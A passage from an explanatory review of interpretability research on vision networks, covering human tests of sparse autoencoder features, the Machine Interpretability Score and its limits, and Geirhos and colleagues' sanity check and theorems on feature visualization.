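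*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also concludes that single units are a poor choice in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, after comparing them with the principal components of their activations. Klindt and colleagues found combinations of units that scored higher than single units, though only on their automated index and in an early layer of one network.

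### Pointing and describing instead of choosing

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin's group replaced both the task and the units. They trained sparse autoencoders on the final layers of six vision transformers and tested people on the resulting features. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were supervised models, trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, trained on broad data for general use. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. The researchers used the same 559 photographs for every network and selected the three features that contributed most to the network's classification of each photograph.

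Participants saw a synthetic image of the feature and nine strongly activating photographs with their heatmaps. In the localizability test, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. The score depends on how the clicked point ranks among all the points in that photograph's heatmap, with 50 for a point of average strength and 100 for the strongest. In the other test, they described the feature in a sentence. The researchers used a separate CLIP model to measure how well each description fitted the images, and also measured how far different people's descriptions agreed. Neither test gives participants a set of answers to choose from, so they can't succeed by ruling out a wrong one. The analysis covers 377 people and about 13,400 responses.

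| Network | Training | Localizability | Agreement between descriptions | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 78.2% |
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 78.9% |
| CLIP | foundation | 79.7 | 0.440 | 78.2% |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 79.6 | 0.458 | 83.9% |
| SigLIP | foundation | 71.4 | 0.443 | 80.0% |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 71.0 | 0.433 | 84.0% |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size, on localizability and on both measures of the descriptions. DINOv2 was the most accurate classifier and had the lowest localizability, yet people felt more confident describing its features than those of any other network. The accuracy figures come from a conference abstract by Colin and colleagues that reports the same localizability results, so it does not independently confirm them.

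Across the six networks, interpretability did not correlate significantly with how well a network classified images, divided them into labelled regions, or told which parts belonged to the same object. With only six networks, a correlation needed to be about 0.8 or stronger to reach significance, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship in either direction. Still, most of the estimates were negative, and none gave any real sign that more capable networks are easier to understand. The 2023 study had reached the same conclusion with a different task, different objects of study and mostly different networks. That study's problem with elimination cannot explain the new result.

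The new tests provide much less evidence about size, because five of the six networks are about equally large. In the only comparison of sizes, people located ViT-B's features more easily than those of the smaller ViT-S and agreed more about what the features showed, although their descriptions fitted the images no better. One pair of networks can't overturn the 2023 finding, but the evidence that greater capability doesn't make networks more interpretable is now stronger than the evidence that greater size doesn't.

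Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can find different features, which adds uncertainty to results that rely on them. When Colin's group trained a second autoencoder for each network, between 50% and 84% of the original features reappeared. Counting only those features changed each localizability score by at most 3.3 points. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual automatic measures of how interpretable these features are in vision networks do not correlate with one another or with a language-model-based score that they had checked in a user study. This is a reason to be cautious about the features and to test them on people.

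Networks whose features respond to more concentrated areas of the image were more interpretable, with higher localizability (a correlation of 0.91) and better descriptions. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher on localizability than DINOv2, though their classification accuracy was almost the same. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no link between concentration and interpretability when they compared single units in 2023, so the pattern may hold only for averages over whole networks, or only for autoencoder features. Networks that grouped objects into broad categories as people do also tended to be more interpretable, but agreement with people about fine visual similarity made no difference.

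## Tests without human participants: an automated score, a sanity check and a proof

In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every unit of several hundred networks on people would cost more than a billion dollars. They replaced the participants with a calculation, the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which estimates how often people would choose correctly for a given unit. That year, Zimmermann also worked on a paper that examined feature visualizations without human participants.

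### How the score works

The MIS compares the query images with the reference images, as a participant would, but uses DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images look. DreamSim uses several vision networks to turn each image into a list of numbers, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Its developers fine-tuned it on people's judgments of which images are similar.

Let $E^+$ be the set of strongly activating references and $E^-$ the set of weakly activating ones, and let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a query image $q$ and the nine images in a set. The difference

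$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$$

is positive if the query image looks more like the strongly activating references. If $q^+$ is the right answer and $q^-$ the wrong one, the estimated probability of choosing correctly is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when nothing favours either query image. A unit's MIS is the average of $p$ over 20 trials with different photographs.

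The constant $\alpha$ controls how confident the estimate becomes as the difference grows. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted it to the human answers for a random 5% of the units in IMI, their public dataset, and report a value of 0.16. With that value, the printed formula cannot produce the average scores of 0.99 that they report for some groups of units. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the expression in square brackets can't exceed 4, and $\sigma(0.16 \times 4)$ is 0.65. The most likely explanation is that they divided by 0.16 instead of multiplying. The appendix doesn't correct the formula, and an earlier version of the paper, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, has the same formula and value.

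An example with invented similarities shows how much this matters:

| | Similarity to strongly activating references | Similarity to weakly activating references |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Wrong answer | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Here $\Delta(q^+)$ is 0.25 and $\Delta(q^-)$ is −0.05, a difference of 0.30. Dividing it by 0.16 gives 1.875, which corresponds to a probability of 87%. Multiplying it by 0.16 instead gives a probability of 51%, barely better than a guess, even though most people would probably find the trial easy.

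Because the score averages probabilities, it also depends on how clear each choice is. If the right answer won all 20 trials by a difference of only 0.05, the unit would score 0.58.

### Agreement with people

Across the units in IMI, the correlation between the MIS and people's accuracy was 0.80. Each unit's human score is based on about 30 answers, so it is noisy, and even a perfect predictor would not match it exactly. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated this noise and estimated that the highest achievable correlation was about 0.82. The MIS therefore predicts people's accuracy about as well as the existing human data can show, and researchers would need more human answers to tell whether a new version was better.

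The correlation between network averages was even higher, at 0.98, but two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, did just as well on these averages, even though their correlations for single units were only about 0.5 and 0.7. There were also 14 averages for only nine networks, because people had done the task in several settings for two of them. If the extra settings are harder versions of the task, as seems likely, the correlation partly reflects the difference between easy and hard tasks.

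In a stronger test, the researchers made predictions before collecting any answers. They computed the MIS for all the GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 units that people had not yet judged, and picked the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in each network. The highest averaged 0.99 in both networks, while the lowest averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. When 236 people did the usual task on these units, their accuracy was close to the predicted values. It was higher for the high-MIS units than for the low-MIS units, with accuracy for randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between the MIS and the new answers was 0.85. Picking units from the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to get, but a score that had only fitted quirks of the old data would not have separated the groups this well.

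The score also worked with feature visualizations as references. Without any retuning, its network averages had a correlation of 0.95 with people's.

### Seventy million units

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which took roughly 1,000 hours on a graphics card. Each network's average score was between about 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units scored around 0.95 in almost every network, so the networks differed mainly in their worst units. In the networks whose scores varied most, some units formed a separate cluster only slightly above 0.5, the score for guessing.

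More accurate networks tended to have lower scores. The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average MIS is −0.5 in the paper's text and −0.54 in its figure. With either value, accuracy accounts for less than a third of the variation between networks, and some networks score almost the same as much less accurate ones. GoogLeNet classifies 69.2% of photographs correctly and scores 0.908, while one version of ResNet-50 classifies 81.2% correctly and scores 0.901. Another network, with 88.1% accuracy, scores 0.864.

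Wider and deeper layers tended to score higher, but both trends were weak. The width trend fits the idea that units become polysemantic when a layer has too few of them for its features. Zimmermann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between relative width and MIS in convolutional and linear layers, but they calculated it after sorting the layers into five groups and averaging each group. For individual layers, the correlation was 0.26. The correlation between depth and MIS similarly fell from 0.85 for groups to 0.38 for individual layers.

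Klindt has since worked on the theory behind the idea that a network needs enough neurons for its features. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove that in an idealized network with exactly as many neurons as there are underlying variables in the data, each neuron encodes a single variable. The proof assumes that activations are never negative and that the network keeps them as small as possible, and it makes further assumptions about the data. The result is a reason to expect single-feature units when the number of neurons matches the number of variables, but it doesn't predict that adding more units will keep helping.

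To see how the MIS changes during training, the researchers also trained one ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training photographs. Its average MIS was above chance before training began, apparently because many of its random units respond to colour. The average rose to about 0.93 after one epoch, mostly because of the later layers, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues hypothesize that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognize. The photographs that most strongly activate some of the affected units fit this hypothesis.

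The MIS therefore measures how easily people can predict a unit's response, whether or not it is useful. von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, found a more extreme example when they removed parts of GoogLeNet. Some of the resulting networks still had high MIS scores even though they classified only about 0.1% of photographs correctly, which is chance level for ImageNet's thousand categories. They point out that a network that only distinguishes colours could be perfectly predictable but useless.

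They also found consistently low scores for units in GoogLeNet's output layer. This is harder to explain, because each of these units stands for a named class, so its top photographs should look alike and its score should be high. In three pruned networks, the scores had almost no correlation with how well the network recognized each class. Zimmermann and colleagues had left out every network's first and last layers, so this doesn't affect their ranking, but it suggests that the MIS can fail even when a unit's meaning is known.

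Zimmermann and colleagues also tried the score on sparse autoencoders and found no systematic gain. They trained most of the autoencoders on a GoogLeNet layer whose own units already averaged 0.912, which left little room for improvement. On a ResNet-50 layer that averaged 0.854, an autoencoder with ten times as many units reached 0.922. This exploratory test covered only two layers, so it is weak evidence of how much sparse autoencoders help in general.

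### Does the score inherit the forced-choice flaw?

People can solve the forced-choice task partly by elimination, as the control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* showed. Rearranging the formula for the MIS shows that it rewards elimination too:

$$\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-) = \big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)\big] + \big[s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)\big].$$

The first bracket measures how much better the right answer matches the strongly activating references than the wrong answer does. The second measures how much better the wrong answer matches the weakly activating references, which corresponds to choosing by elimination. In the invented example, the brackets are 0.20 and 0.10. If the strongly activating references carried no information, the first bracket would be zero, but the estimated probability would still be 65%.

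People could also use elimination, so the score's close agreement with them doesn't rule out this problem. Zimmermann and colleagues mention both strategies in their appendix but don't report how much each contributes to the MIS. The differences between networks are small enough that elimination could affect the ranking. All 835 averages lie within 11 points of one another, and the two networks in the control experiment had baselines more than six points apart. Researchers could compute a version of the score from the strongly activating references alone and check whether GoogLeNet still comes first and whether accurate networks still score lower. Until someone does, the ranking, despite its much larger sample, is uncertain for the same reason as the 2023 comparison.

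Using the MIS as a training target would create a further problem. Zimmermann and colleagues open their paper by remarking that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize", and they hope researchers will train networks to be more interpretable. They also warn that developers could end up with networks that score well while their decisions remain obscure, and that mistaking a high score for trustworthiness could be a safety risk. The results from early training and from pruning suggest how this could happen, since a network could raise its score by having more units respond to plain colours.

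### Do visualizations and photographs take the same path?

A high MIS with synthetic references would show that they resemble the right photographs, but not whether the network processes both in the same way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied that question in *Don't trust your eyes*. Robert Geirhos led the project and ran its main test on an ordinary network, and Blair Bilodeau, a statistician at the University of Toronto, proved its theorems. The paper first shows that someone with access to a network can build a version whose visualizations do not reflect its behaviour on photographs, which makes feature visualization unreliable for outside audits.

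Few people will face a network altered to deceive them, so the researchers also devised a sanity check for ordinary networks. They used the output layer of GoogLeNet, where each unit's intended meaning is known. If the visualization of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognizes cats, then feeding that image into the network should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does.

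For each layer, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations caused by two images, using a rank correlation that is high when the same units respond most strongly to both. They computed the average correlation between photographs of the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), between photographs of different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and between a class's visualization and its photographs ($r_{\text{vis}}$). They then put the result on a common scale:

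$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A value of 1 means a cat visualization resembles cat photographs as much as the photographs resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of aeroplanes or pizza do.

The similarity was close to 0 throughout roughly the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. Two other ways of measuring similarity gave the same result. The researchers accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges and textures. But similarity was also low in middle layers that Olah's group had described as responding to parts of objects, where a good visualization of a cat should have something in common with a cat. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural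 images.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the test supports. The correlation covers all the units in a layer, including many that have nothing to do with cats. A visualization could contain the right ears and paws and still get a low value because its strange colours and repeated patterns activate hundreds of other units. The test also covers only the output units of one network and one visualization method. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that synthetic images activate units far more strongly than any photographs do. Developers of newer methods can also run this inexpensive test before they recruit participants, although Geirhos and colleagues point out that a method that passes could still be misleading.

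### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Better visualization methods might pass the sanity check, but the paper's theorems establish a limit on any method based on maximizing activation. A unit is a function from images to numbers, and a perfect feature visualization shows only where that function is highest. The limit holds even if a person also knows the image with the lowest activation and both activation values.

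With only this information, the person can guess that a new image's activation lies halfway between the two extremes and be wrong by at most half the unit's range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of reading the visualization can guarantee a smaller error. For any method and any unit, another possible unit has the same visualization, and for that unit the method's prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image. They prove a similar result for the easier question of whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

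The functions $x^{10}$ and $1-(1-x)^{10}$ show why. Between $x=0$ and $x=1$, both rise steadily from 0 to 1, so they have the same minimum and maximum in the same places. At $x=0.5$, the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999. Someone who knows only the extremes can't tell which function they have, so any value they predict at $x=0.5$ will be off by at least 0.499 for one of the two.

If $x$ measured how closely an image matches a unit's visualization, the first unit would respond only to near-perfect matches, while the second would respond strongly to a partial match. The two units would have identical visualizations but behave very differently on most photographs.

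The theorems hold for neural networks in general and for networks trained to minimize their errors. They also hold under several stronger assumptions, such as that the function only rises as its inputs increase, as both functions in the example do. Of the kinds of function the researchers considered, only constant functions and straight-line functions of a single variable have full guarantees. Knowing a low limit on how quickly a unit's activation can change is enough to tell whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, but not to predict it accurately.

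The theorems don't contradict the experiments in which people predicted units' responses from synthetic images with up to 82% accuracy. They prove that any given way of reading visualizations would fail for some possible unit, but not that trained networks contain many such units. People also use knowledge that the theorems leave out. For example, people assume that a unit whose visualization shows fur will respond to photographs of furry animals, and for many units this is true. The forced-choice task was easy because it used extreme query images. With less extreme images, people's accuracy fell close to chance, and this is the part of the range where the theorems give the least reason to trust visualizations.

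The same reasoning applies to natural exemplars, which also show only what activates a unit most strongly. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always combining visualizations with photographs and other methods. But they note that other researchers have found ways to manipulate natural exemplars too, so the combination may still mislead.

Geirhos and colleagues advise keeping feature visualization for exploration but not using it for confirmation. For example, a researcher who suspects from a synthetic image that a unit detects fur can test this on photographs with and without fur, including ones that activate the unit only moderately. Geirhos and colleagues see two possible ways to make visualizations that people could rely on without such checks. Researchers could base the images on something other than maximum activation, or they could build networks with a simpler structure, such as more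 nearly linear units, so that the maximum reveals more about the rest of the function.
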